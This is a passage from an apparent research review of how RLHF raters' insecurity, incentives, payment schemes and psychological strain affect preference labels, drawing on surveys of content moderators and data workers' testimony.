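The two papers share much of their mathematics but identify different causes. Flattery depends on how the answer relates to the user's belief. A rater may favor the agreeing answer because it seems kinder, or because she shares the user's mistake. Neither explanation requires her to be strained. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. With rater state bias, the same person would prefer different answers under different conditions.

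Even flattery is not uniformly favored in preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, however, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The size and direction of the difference varied between datasets, depending partly on how the developers had organized the annotation. Anyone looking for an effect of rater strain would have to separate it from this variation.

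### When another answer is safer to report

A rater whose judgment hasn't changed may still have a reason to hide it. Several studies describe this pressure among data workers, most of whom labeled images or products rather than chatbot answers. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reports that instructions threatened workers with bans for careless responses, and that in practice a response counted as accurate if it matched the client's view. An annotator in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) described the work as trying "to guess what the client would value the most".

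A simple calculation shows how insecurity can change a label without changing an opinion. Suppose a rater thinks A is better but puts the chance that the checker will accept only B at 70%, and the chance that the checker will accept only A at 30%. A mismatch costs her L dollars in lost work. She dislikes misreporting and would pay h dollars to avoid it. Her expected costs are:

report A: 0.7 × L

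report B: 0.3 × L + h

She reports B if 0.4 × L is greater than h. With h at $1, she stays honest if a mismatch costs her only the $2 fee for the task, because reporting B would save her 80 cents on average. If a mismatch costs her a $20 shift, reporting B saves her $8 on average, so she gives the answer she thinks is wrong. Her opinion of the two answers and of the checker is the same in both cases. Experiments on cheating and pay test whether people respond to incentives this way.

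When many raters choose the label they expect a checker to accept, their labels can look better because they agree more often. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, but all of them choose B because they expect the checker to accept it, their labels will agree completely even though most of them prefer A.

| Raters who report what they expect the checker to accept | Labels for A | Labels that match the rater's own judgment | Chance that two raters agree |
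|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% | 52% |
| Half | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| All | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Agreement falls to 50% when a sixth of the raters give safe answers, then rises to 100% as the labels become less honest. A manager who tracked only agreement would conclude that quality had improved.

The same formula applies, with δ now standing for a change in what raters report. In the middle row, f = 0.5, and δ = −0.6 because raters who play safe never choose A. The average falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and the reward gap between A and B changes from about +0.41 to −0.85. The reward model therefore scores B higher, although most raters prefer A. Dishonest reporting could produce a larger δ than a changed judgment, since a rule such as "always pick the polite one" can override a rater's opinion completely.

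Raters can also protect themselves by avoiding hard items. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes annotators who had to decide whether two listings were for the same product. When one couldn't tell whether an item was a film or a video game, a colleague advised her to skip it, because a fall in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. Skipping removes ambiguous cases from the data, so the remaining labels will tend to agree more, even though no one has made a false report.

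Economists described the incentive long before RLHF. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modeled a firm that can judge an employee's work only by a supervisor's opinion. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model, the employee can work to get a good estimate of some quantity, and the supervisor has a rougher estimate. The supervisor has nothing else to check the employee's estimate against, so the employee is rewarded for coming close to the supervisor's. The employee then has a reason to guess the supervisor's estimate instead of reporting what the work revealed. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its employees honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard.

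When a rater judges medical answers, conforming to a checker who knows more medicine than she does may make her labels more accurate. But if the developer wants to know which of two acceptable answers people prefer, it is paying for the rater's own opinion.

### Paying for honest answers

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes that reward honesty when nobody can check the answer. The simplest, output agreement, pays a rater whenever her answer matches another rater's, which encourages raters to guess the popular answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but writes "lynx" because the other rater is unlikely to know the species. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out that raters could also collect the maximum payment by all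 submitting the same answer to every question.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, tries to protect minority opinions. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. An answer earns more if it proves more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share of raters who gave it / average predicted share)

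The average here is a geometric one. A separate part of the payment rewards accurate predictions, so raters have no reason to distort those.

Suppose all raters start out thinking it equally likely that half of them prefer A and that only a tenth do. A rater who prefers A takes her own preference as evidence that half do. She raises the probability of that to 83% and expects about 43% of raters to choose A. A rater who prefers B expects only about 24% to choose A. Output agreement would give the first rater a reason to report B, because she expects about 57% of the others to choose it.

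Under the truth serum, her expected score is higher if she reports A. If half of the raters prefer A, the average prediction for A is about 32.4%, because those who prefer B underestimated it. A then scores ln(0.50 / 0.324), or about +0.43, and B scores −0.27. If only a tenth prefer A, A scores −0.95 and B scores +0.20. Weighting these scores by her own probabilities, she expects about +0.20 for reporting A and −0.19 for reporting B. By the same calculation, a rater who prefers B would expect a higher score for reporting B.

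This works only if the other raters are honest and everyone starts from the same beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies a related scheme to language models, calls shared starting beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. The first condition may well hold for raters who have worked on one project for months and know which answers are usually accepted.

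Workers can also coordinate on false reports in practice. Lehmann describes an experiment in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk repeatedly played a simple game under a related payment scheme. They soon settled on false reports that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. The conditions were unfavorable to the scheme because workers could see the possible payments and telling the truth took no effort. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that paying for honesty is better than not paying for it.

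Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and found limited, generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful, partly because few participants can understand them. Most tests of the truth serum simply told people that honest answers would earn them the most, and this statement often worked by itself. In one experiment, people who made real donations gave 44% of their earnings. People asked what they would give said 77%, but those who had also been told that honesty paid said 47%. But the statement isn't always true, and raters who have seen good work rejected may not believe it.

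*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) describes a simpler scheme for pairwise comparisons like those in RLHF, which doesn't require raters to predict anything. Suppose one rater compares A with B, a second compares a new answer C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater prefers A, she should expect C to do better against B than against A. The scheme gives her a bonus if she and the second rater both choose the first-named answer or both choose the second-named one, and an equal penalty if she matches the third rater in the same way. If everybody always picks the first-named answer, the bonus and penalty cancel. In two existing datasets, of sushi preferences and of data from the music site Last.fm, the payments favored truthful reports. The proof assumes that preferences are consistent across the three answers and that raters care only about their average payment.

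That last assumption is hardest to defend for insecure workers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that honesty may stop being the best strategy when a reward depends on passing a threshold. For example, honest work might earn a score of 70 in four weeks out of five and 40 in the other, while safe answers always earn 60. Honest work has the higher average, 64. But if a platform dismisses anyone who scores below 50, an honest rater has a one-in-five chance of losing her job each week, while a rater who gives safe answers has no risk of dismissal.

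Zhang and colleagues propose schemes in which honesty gives a rater the best chance of passing any score threshold. One scheme, for questions with two possible answers, sets in advance how many times each answer should appear. If a rater gives one answer too often, the scheme flips some of her reports at random, so overusing the popular answer gains her nothing. The guarantee depends on how raters' opinions relate to one another and covers only the scheme's own score, so it doesn't protect a rater whose manager also compares her labels with a list of approved answers.

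*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work on RLHF methods that remove the incentive to misreport preferences, and reports a trade-off between that protection and the quality of the final model. None of these schemes would correct a sincere change in judgment. If months of distressing prompts had led a fifth of raters to prefer B, a truth serum that worked perfectly would pay them for reporting that preference.

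## Surveys and clinical interviews on mental health

Most of the evidence on how common psychological strain is among raters comes from content moderators. Since 2024, three research teams have given moderators standard mental health questionnaires, and one also conducted diagnostic interviews. High scores were common in every sample. The studies are evidence of harm to workers, but none measured how accurate the participants' decisions were, so they don't show whether strain makes labels worse. One study included data labelers for comparison, but none identified any participants who rate chatbot answers.

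### Two surveys by one team

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous online survey of content moderators. The researchers recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Of the 213 people who began it, 167 finished. Most lived in the UK or elsewhere in Europe, and on average they had worked as moderators for more than four years.

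The main questionnaire was the CORE-10, which has ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. The questions cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm. Of the moderators, 34.6% had moderate-to-severe distress, and 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. Only 6.9% scored in the healthy range. On a separate wellbeing scale, 27.4% were in the low range, compared with about 15% of the general public.

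That survey was open to anyone, and the most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to respond. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) therefore repeated it at one company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. The company's trust and safety staff sent the link to its roughly 200 moderators, and 160 replied. Of these, 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress, 33.8% scored 13 or more on the CORE-10, and 28.8% had low wellbeing.

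Distress was lower than in the first survey, perhaps because fewer moderators saw distressing material daily (29% at the company, compared with 41% in the earlier sample). The company's moderators were also younger, newer to the job and mostly based in Asia.

The high response rate limits how much non-response could have distorted the result. The 24.4% with moderate-to-severe distress were 39 people. The rate across the company would be about 20% if none of the 40 or so moderators who didn't reply had that level of distress, and about 40% if all of them did.

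### Moderators compared with data labelers

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, studied two samples, with funding from Microsoft. The larger sample had 166 moderators, whom the researchers emailed through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Most earned $30,000 a year or less. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material, and two-thirds of them handled images or accounts of child abuse.

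The questionnaires in this study had established cut-offs for probable diagnoses. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness after a trauma. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has accepted repeated exposure to the details of other people's traumas as a possible cause, including exposure on a screen if it happens at work. In the international sample, 25.9% had probable PTSD and 48.5% had probable depression. Among the 90 people who reported a trauma that met the manual's definition, 47.8% had probable PTSD. Moderators recalled having about 13 intrusive memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

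The second sample, in the Seattle area, had 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 people who labeled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see disturbing material at work. The groups were similar in age, education, income and type of employer, and more than half of each group earned at least $90,000 a year. Trainee clinical psychologists, supervised by licensed psychologists, interviewed all 45 people and invited them back after three months.

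| Measure | Moderators (19) | Labelers and technical support (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, by questionnaire | 89.5% | 50.0% |
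| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The comparison group gives some idea of how distressed similar workers are without the disturbing material. In that group, 31% passed the threshold for depression, compared with 42% of moderators. Both rates are well above those in studies cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which between 2.2% and 10.4% of the general population had depression over a year, so comparing moderators only with the general population could overstate the effect of moderation. Neither the difference in depression between the two groups nor the one in PTSD was statistically significant. With so few people, the moderators' true rate of depression could plausibly be anything from 17 points below the comparison group's to 40 points above it.

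The interviews showed a clearer difference between the groups. Three moderators and nobody in the comparison group had a current mood disorder, which Gauthier and colleagues describe as an eightfold difference in risk. That ratio is based on three cases, and if three cases were distributed at random among the 45 participants, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time.

Interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, at an average of 5.6 on an 80-point scale, compared with 0.04 for the comparison group. Both averages are low, and the interview's design probably exaggerates the gap. Interviewers rated symptoms only if a person had experienced a qualifying trauma. They recorded such a trauma for all 19 moderators but for only one person in the comparison group, so the other 25 apparently scored zero without answering the symptom questions. On the questionnaire,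 however, about two-thirds of the comparison group had reported a qualifying trauma.

The difference in physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach problems, doesn't have this weakness. After three months, the differences in physical symptoms and depression were no longer statistically significant, but the gap in interviewer-rated PTSD symptoms persisted. The higher rate of past depression among moderators is hard to interpret because some episodes may have happened before they took the job.

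Ordinary labeling looked much less harmful than moderation in clinicians' assessments, and somewhat less harmful in workers' questionnaires. This is a reason not to apply the moderators' rates to raters who compare essays. Gauthier and colleagues warn that AI red teaming could carry risks similar to moderation's, but they didn't study red teamers.

The comparison group was not especially healthy either, as more than a third of its members drank at hazardous levels. Gauthier and colleagues don't report separate results for labelers and support staff. Dealing with frustrated customers can be stressful. In the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 moderators had previously worked in customer support, and half of those who had changed jobs said their wellbeing had improved. If support staff raised the average distress of the Seattle comparison group, labeling may be less harmful than the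 table suggests.

### Moderators in Africa and people who have left

The highest distress scores come from *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 134 people from 12 African countries. Nearly all had moderated for Meta or TikTok through outsourcing companies. The research team, which included former moderators, recruited through moderators' online groups and later interviewed 15 of the participants. The interviewees blamed their distress on their working conditions as well as the content, citing expired work permits, low pay and company counselors they didn't trust.

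The average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that Spence and DeMarco found at the company they studied. Abdelkadir and colleagues put 55% of participants in the two most serious categories, "moderate-to-severe" and "severe". Spence and DeMarco use "moderate-to-severe" more broadly, to include people with moderate distress. By their definition, 64% of the African moderators still working for TikTok had moderate-to-severe distress, compared with 24% at the company.

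Most surveys of moderators include only current moderators, but 83 of these 134 participants had left the job. Among TikTok moderators, the 34 who had left averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, and the 44 who remained averaged 17.2. Of those who had left, 47% were in the two most serious categories, compared with 32% of those who remained.

Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting harm, partly because they found no sign that distress was lower among people who had been out of the job longer. But they surveyed people only once, and the most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to leave. Losing a job can also cause distress, and former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't. People who recover may also leave moderators' online groups, so the survey may have missed them.

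The results for Meta are even harder to interpret because all 49 Meta moderators in the study had left the job. The researchers did not recruit current moderators, who worked at a secret site and might have faced scrutiny for taking part. Of the former Meta moderators, 78% were in the two most serious categories, compared with 38% of all TikTok moderators. The platforms differed little once the analysis accounted for employment and other factors.

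Abdelkadir and colleagues also cite a December 2024 Guardian report that a medical assessment in Kenya had diagnosed more than 140 Facebook moderators with severe PTSD. This is far more serious than the one case the Seattle interviewers found among 19 well-paid Americans. The number of diagnoses doesn't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general, but it is a reason not to treat the Seattle result as typical.

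### Whether more disturbing material means more distress

The studies appear to disagree about whether seeing more disturbing material makes moderators more distressed. Both surveys by Spence's team found a dose-response relation, meaning that distress rises with exposure. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between distress and hours of exposure, and put more weight on workplace culture, ongoing stress and ways of coping. Abdelkadir and colleagues found that each step up their seven-step scale of how often people saw harmful content was associated with a CORE-10 distress score 0.9 points higher, or about 5.4 points between the lowest step and the highest.

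Different measures of exposure probably explain much of this conflict. Spence's team asked how often moderators saw something distressing, and compared those who saw it daily with those who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues asked how many hours a day people spent on such material. Their participants had to moderate for at least six hours a week to take part, and the international moderators most commonly reported two hours of distressing material a day. Most of them would have been in the "daily" group in Spence's surveys.

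The two results are therefore compatible. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, the average CORE-10 score was 16.9 with daily exposure, 12.7 with weekly or monthly exposure, and 12.3 with less. Almost all of the difference was between daily and less frequent exposure, which looks more like a threshold than a steady rise. If there is a threshold, a study of people who are nearly all above it will find little difference by exposure.

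Gauthier and colleagues' results also don't rule out a real effect of longer hours. In the international sample, each extra hour a day was associated with a score 0.27 points higher on a 27-point depression scale. Given the margin of error, the difference for four extra hours could be anywhere from half a point lower to 2.6 points higher. The Seattle analysis covered a wider range of exposure because it included the comparison group, but it had too few people for a precise estimate.

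Another reason for the conflict is what each analysis held constant. In the first survey by Spence's team, moderators with daily exposure scored 3.4 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw distressing material less than monthly, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. The researchers then added three features of working life:

- whether moderators talked to colleagues about distressing material,
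- whether they received feedback on how their work helped users,
- whether they felt bad about taking breaks.

The difference fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. These three features accounted for a further 23% of the variation in distress, while exposure had accounted for about 3%.

One explanation is that people with daily exposure tend to have less supportive workplaces, and that the workplace causes most of the harm. Another is that disturbing material harms people partly by making them withdraw from colleagues or feel guilty about stopping. In that case, controlling for those factors hides part of the harm. Spence and colleagues suggest that trouble with breaks may be a symptom of distress. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

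The same problem is more serious in Gauthier and colleagues' analysis, which controlled for how many intrusive memories of work people had and how much the worst one upset them. Intrusive memories are a symptom of PTSD, and disturbing material is their most likely source. Controlling for them therefore excluded the main way longer hours would probably do harm. The PTSD analysis also left out everyone who hadn't reported a qualifying trauma.

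The evidence for Gauthier and colleagues' alternative is mixed too. Moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace culture were more depressed in both samples but did not have more PTSD symptoms. No measure of working life predicted either condition three months later. The strongest predictor was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser", which is nearly a symptom of depression itself.

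Negative thoughts, stress and avoidant coping, such as giving up or drinking to forget, predicted depression three months later. But these analyses didn't adjust for how depressed people were at the start. Someone who was depressed throughout would have had negative thoughts at the first interview and depression at the second, even if the thoughts hadn't caused the depression.

On balance, daily exposure to disturbing material seems to be associated with more distress than occasional exposure, and working conditions seem to matter at least as much as frequency. Nobody has shown whether the sixth hour of exposure in a day does more harm than the second hour. Researchers could test this by studying a company that changes its daily exposure limit at some sites before others.

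### What the questionnaires can measure

Measurement is a weak point in all of this research. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) covers 143 papers that tested mental health questionnaires in related occupations, and describes 12 measures that might suit people who review harmful content. Researchers designed most of these measures for nurses, therapists and social workers, who meet the people they help. One burnout questionnaire has an item on whether patients or clients blame the worker for their problems, which makes little sense to someone classifying videos.

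Some scales also count exposure to distressing material towards the trauma score, which makes them poorly suited to testing whether exposure harms moderators. Half of the eight items on the Vicarious Trauma Scale concern a person's work, including whether it involves distressing material. Moderators with more exposure would therefore get higher trauma scores even if they felt no worse. Gonzalez and Matias advise researchers to redesign this scale before using it on content reviewers.

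Spence's team wrote its own 17-item scale for secondary and vicarious trauma, with items such as "I often feel sad". The scale has no clinical cut-off, so neither survey shows what share of moderators had secondary traumatic stress. The scale may also partly measure general distress, because its scores correlated strongly with scores for general distress on the CORE-10 (.65 in the first survey and .77 in the second).

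General questionnaires for depression and distress fit moderators better, but they are screening tools and can't establish a diagnosis. In the Seattle sample, five of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD based on a questionnaire, but only one had PTSD based on an interview. Some of those five may have reported symptoms from a trauma outside work. The probable PTSD rate of about 26% in both samples is therefore best understood as the share of moderators who need a proper assessment.

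The baseline for comparison is uncertain, because Spence and DeMarco cite an average CORE-10 score of 4.7 in the general population, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. On this measure of distress, the company's moderators scored more than twice the lower average but barely above the higher one. The African moderators scored far above both.

Gonzalez and Matias strongly discourage comparing countries with scales that nobody has validated for that purpose. Their warning is relevant to Abdelkadir and colleagues' finding that African moderators are worse off than moderators elsewhere. There is evidence that the wellbeing scale in that study works in Tanzania and South Africa, and that a longer version of the CORE-10 works in Kenya. But even when a questionnaire works well in two countries, the same score can mean different things in each.

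Their "global" comparison also came from the single company that Spence and DeMarco studied. About two-thirds of the African moderators saw distressing material several times a day, while most of the company's moderators didn't see it daily. The gap in distress is probably too large to be explained entirely by differences in how people answer, but it could reflect heavier content or the inclusion of former moderators rather than the region.

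### Who is missing from the samples

Distressed moderators may be more likely to answer a survey about mental health because the topic matters to them, or less likely because they want to avoid reminders of the work. Recruitment through moderators' groups may also favor people with grievances. Abdelkadir and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed moderators with fewer ties to others, as well as people who feared breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

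When researchers recruit through an employer, staff may instead understate their symptoms if they suspect that a manager will see their answers, even when the survey is anonymous. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who worried about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing service reported more distress, so the most distressed moderators may also have been the most guarded. A peer reviewer of the paper, based in Asia, warned that employees in hierarchical companies there tend to rate what their employer provides favorably, even anonymously. The company also approved the final manuscript and did not allow the researchers to share the data.

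Surveys of current staff will understate harm if distressed people quit sooner. Suppose 100 people start moderating and 40 become seriously distressed. If half of those 40 quit but only 10 of the other 60 do, 20 of the 70 left to survey will be distressed, or 29% instead of 40%. This could be why Spence and colleagues found no link between distress and time in the job, although moderators may also get used to the material.

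Routine quality checks could also remove affected people. Gauthier and colleagues excluded 15 international participants who failed at least two attention checks, and Abdelkadir and colleagues excluded 14 people who finished in under five minutes. Both precautions are sensible, but exhausted people may be more likely to answer carelessly.

None of the studies assessed people before they started moderating. Some moderators may already have been depressed, or may have taken the job because they had few alternatives. The surveys therefore can't establish that moderation caused the symptoms, though the Seattle interviews and the link between symptoms and daily exposure make it likely that the work contributes.

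### The missing link to accuracy

Employers often have records that could show whether distress affects the quality of moderators' decisions. Spence and colleagues note that companies can expect moderators to classify more than 95% of content correctly, and enforcing such a target requires checking their decisions. None of the research teams matched the results of those checks with participants' questionnaire scores.

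Of these studies, Spence and DeMarco's survey came closest to measuring the quality of moderators' work, with a question about the company's wellbeing service. A third of the moderators said the service had made them more productive, but this was their own impression, and a productive moderator can still make mistakes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions and reduced efficiency could be warning signs of stress during a shift, but they did not test whether distressed moderators were slower or less efficient.

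Researchers could match the records if workers could trust them not to share their answers with managers. Even then, samples of this size might be too small to detect an effect as weak as the link between surface acting and performance in service jobs.

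## What workers report about emotional demands, monitoring and insecure contracts

Questionnaire scores can show how distressed a group of workers is, but not what they did while working. Some workers have described this in essays, interviews and surveys. Most of their testimony is about harm to them, but a smaller number of raters also describe rushing, skipping tasks, judging subjects they didn't understand, or having a chatbot do part of the work. Those statements are weak evidence about the quality of their labels, because none of the accounts includes the labels the worker submitted.

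### Affection and gratitude on demand

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained as an air cargo agent in Kenya, couldn't find work in aviation, and took a job labeling data for Sama in Nairobi. The pay didn't cover his family's basic needs, so he also became a text chat operator for a company called New Media Services. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) describes running three to five invented personas at once and holding romantic, often sexual conversations with lonely users. On the same day he might play a 24-year-old lesbian student in California and a 30-year-old gay man in Florida. Other operators ran the same personas on other shifts, so he had to read back through each chat before replying and hide the change of operator from the user. The company paid him $0.05 a message and tracked his response time and how engaged the users were.

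The platform's rules didn't let him refuse or skip a chat. When a man asked him for sex, he had to reply as a willing woman and stay polite and seductive despite his revulsion. A non-disclosure agreement kept him from telling anyone what the job involved, including his wife, who thought he was fixing servers. He writes that he slept badly, withdrew from his family and felt guilty at church. Another operator told him that her work in ministry had suffered, and a third told him that his partner had left with their two-year-old son.

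This is strong testimony of harm, but its connection with AI is uncertain. Asia writes in his preface that he impersonated and trained AI companions, but later explains that he inferred this. Users sometimes asked whether he was real, the platform recorded every message, and when he read about AI companions, he concluded that the company was probably using his chats to train them. The company never confirmed it. He also wrote messages rather than rating them, so his account can't show whether strain affects ratings.

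The platform periodically asked operators to prove that they were human. Asia once answered wrongly, defending his persona by insisting that he was a real woman and describing "my" periods and dating experiences. He had played the role for so long that he misunderstood a simple question. This is one man's memory of a single incident, but it suggests that performing an identity can interfere with a worker's judgment even when the worker is trying to answer correctly.

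Some data companies openly pay people to act out emotions. According to 凤凰网, demand for voice performers has surged as developers try to improve spoken conversation, and one advertisement sought speech that would sound genuine and move the listener. An aspiring screenwriter recorded himself pretending to ask a chatbot for a workout plan while he clattered pots and pans in his kitchen. He doesn't report any distress. Acted emotion may differ from real emotion in ways that affect a model, but treating the performers better wouldn't solve that problem.

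Most raters direct their emotional displays at managers. 凤凰网 describes Mercor contractors who politely begged for more hours in a group chat, mentioning their children's birthdays or the rent. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes the original English feature, which describes colleagues' "desperate gratitude" when managers announced new work at 7 p.m. This is emotional labor because the workers hope that seeming cheerful and available will bring them income. It takes place alongside the rating and doesn't necessarily affect any label.

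### Ratings that draw on personal experience

Some tasks require raters to draw on their own feelings and memories. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 30 crowd workers, recruited through the online study platform Prolific, rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a beauty product. The researchers wrote both to raise questions of gender discrimination. After rating them, participants highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked them to parts of their own identity, such as gender or class, and explained the link. The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Five participants later gave interviews.

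Several participants found the task uncomfortable. One man became emotional when he remembered trying to assimilate as a child. A white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another woman hesitated to share intimate details until she learned that Prolific wouldn't pass them on. Some participants contributed very little. One man explained a highlighted passage with only the word "Women", and a woman wrote a comment unrelated to fairness. Arzberger and colleagues call this "strategic withdrawal" and interpret it as a decision not to invest more effort. They don't report either worker's own account of the reason, and haste or confusion could have produced the same answers.

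The withdrawal they describe affected the explanations, which came after the ratings. One participant had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but when she reread it while reflecting, she objected that a requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. The study doesn't report a second rating, so only her opinion changed. Her case also complicates the idea that emotional demands make labels worse, because her quick first rating, the kind that most projects collect, was less considered than her later opinion.

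*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) describes a later experiment that measured the labels themselves. Sixty annotators talked to a chatbot about a contested situation involving immigration, religion or gender. The chatbot drew out their own experience and turned it into a short first-person narrative, which they could consult while judging ten ambiguous posts on the same subject. Another 44 annotators judged the posts without this preparation.

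The prepared annotators gave an average harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the others. They called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5%, and agreed with each other less. A larger share of the prepared group judged immigration posts, which could have distorted the averages, but 25 of the 30 individual posts also got higher ratings after preparation. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have sensed they were expected to notice harm, but argue that this would have made the ratings more alike. The experiment is evidence that labels depend partly on which experiences a rater has in mind. Because these annotators were not under strain, it doesn't show whether months of distressing work would have a similar effect.

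### Disturbing material and the cost of refusing it

Raters who handle violent or sexual material describe harm more plainly. Much of the testimony from American raters appears in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy organization. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers employed by 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them.

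Seventy percent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most of them could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. Even where the vendor permits opting out, raters can lose income by doing so. A worker at Telus, a vendor that supplies raters to Google, had seen videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and said there might be no other tasks. Another contractor on Google projects described queues of material about mutilation, suicide and child sexual abuse. Workers had to ask a team leader before leaving a task, and nobody debriefed them afterwards. Only 1% of respondents had a time limit on sensitive work, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

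A rater in Texas with complex PTSD said the worst part was having to stay silent and keep working, because any complaint could end the job. The vendor may never have stated this as a rule, but it functions as a display rule, even for someone who works with text on a screen.

None of these workers said that the material had changed their ratings. A Telus worker in Virginia came closest, saying that the work could leave them lethargic or sick, or unable to continue. Lethargy might make labels less accurate. When workers stop, the remaining labels come from people who tolerate the material better. One such person, a former victims' advocate, always signs up for sensitive tasks and feels a duty to do them. If raters like this judge harm differently from those who leave, the data will shift even if no individual rater changes how they rate.

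A former Outlier worker who did adversarial testing (trying to make a model fail) complained about the pay terms rather than the content. Workers had two hours per task and earned nothing if the model didn't fail in that time. These terms give testers a reason to submit a doubtful failure as a real one when time is running out, though this worker didn't report doing so.

### Too little time to be accurate

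Workers' most direct statements about label accuracy concern time limits. Vendors often set an "average estimated time" for each task. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker said that raters could have five minutes to check whether a three-hour YouTube video broke the rules, and that any extra time was unpaid. The worker said this caused "issues with actually doing my job and being accurate".

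The incentive is strong at the wages these workers report. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus, earned $14 an hour. At that rate, a task with a five-minute allowance pays $1.17. A rater who takes ten minutes earns $7 an hour, and one who watches the whole three-hour video earns about 39 cents an hour.

These errors would tend to be missed violations, because a rater who sees five minutes of a long video can easily miss a violation but will rarely imagine one. Suppose the video contains a single five-minute violation, and three raters each watch a random five-minute stretch at normal speed. Each has about a 6% chance of seeing any of the violation, and the chance that at least two of them see it is about 1%. A majority vote would therefore be more likely to miss the violation than a single rater. The time limit would cause these errors even if the raters weren't tired or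 upset, so this would not be rater state bias.

Other accounts describe similar pressure. The former Outlier worker sometimes had five minutes to read, grade and write feedback on an essay-length answer. A rater at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, checked facts all day with five minutes for each task and compared the job to factory work. A colleague recalled a manager telling raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the vendor hadn't yet secured the project.

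Some raters protect their accuracy by skipping or escalating tasks. More than 60% said they did so at least occasionally because the allotted time was too short, and 33% did so every week. This may keep some careless labels out of the dataset, but it probably leaves the developer with the least feedback on the longest and hardest tasks.

### Subjects that raters don't know

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 46% of respondents said that they got tasks without adequate training several times a week or more, and 37% said this happened only "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. The organizations also report that 87% regularly got such tasks, but that figure is less useful because it seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never".

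Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters of its Gemini chatbot to skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge. It then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, which made judgments outside raters' expertise more common. A rater without medical training can usually judge whether a medical answer is clear, but not whether its dosage is right, so these ratings may favor smooth writing over accuracy, as hurried ones do.

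Andrew Lauzon, a rater at Google's contractor GlobalLogic and a union member, described another shortcut. He said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour researching it themselves, because managers wanted as many data points as possible. If Gemini makes the same error as the answer under review, the rater will approve the error. Lauzon was describing an instruction from managers, so this too could happen to a contented rater.

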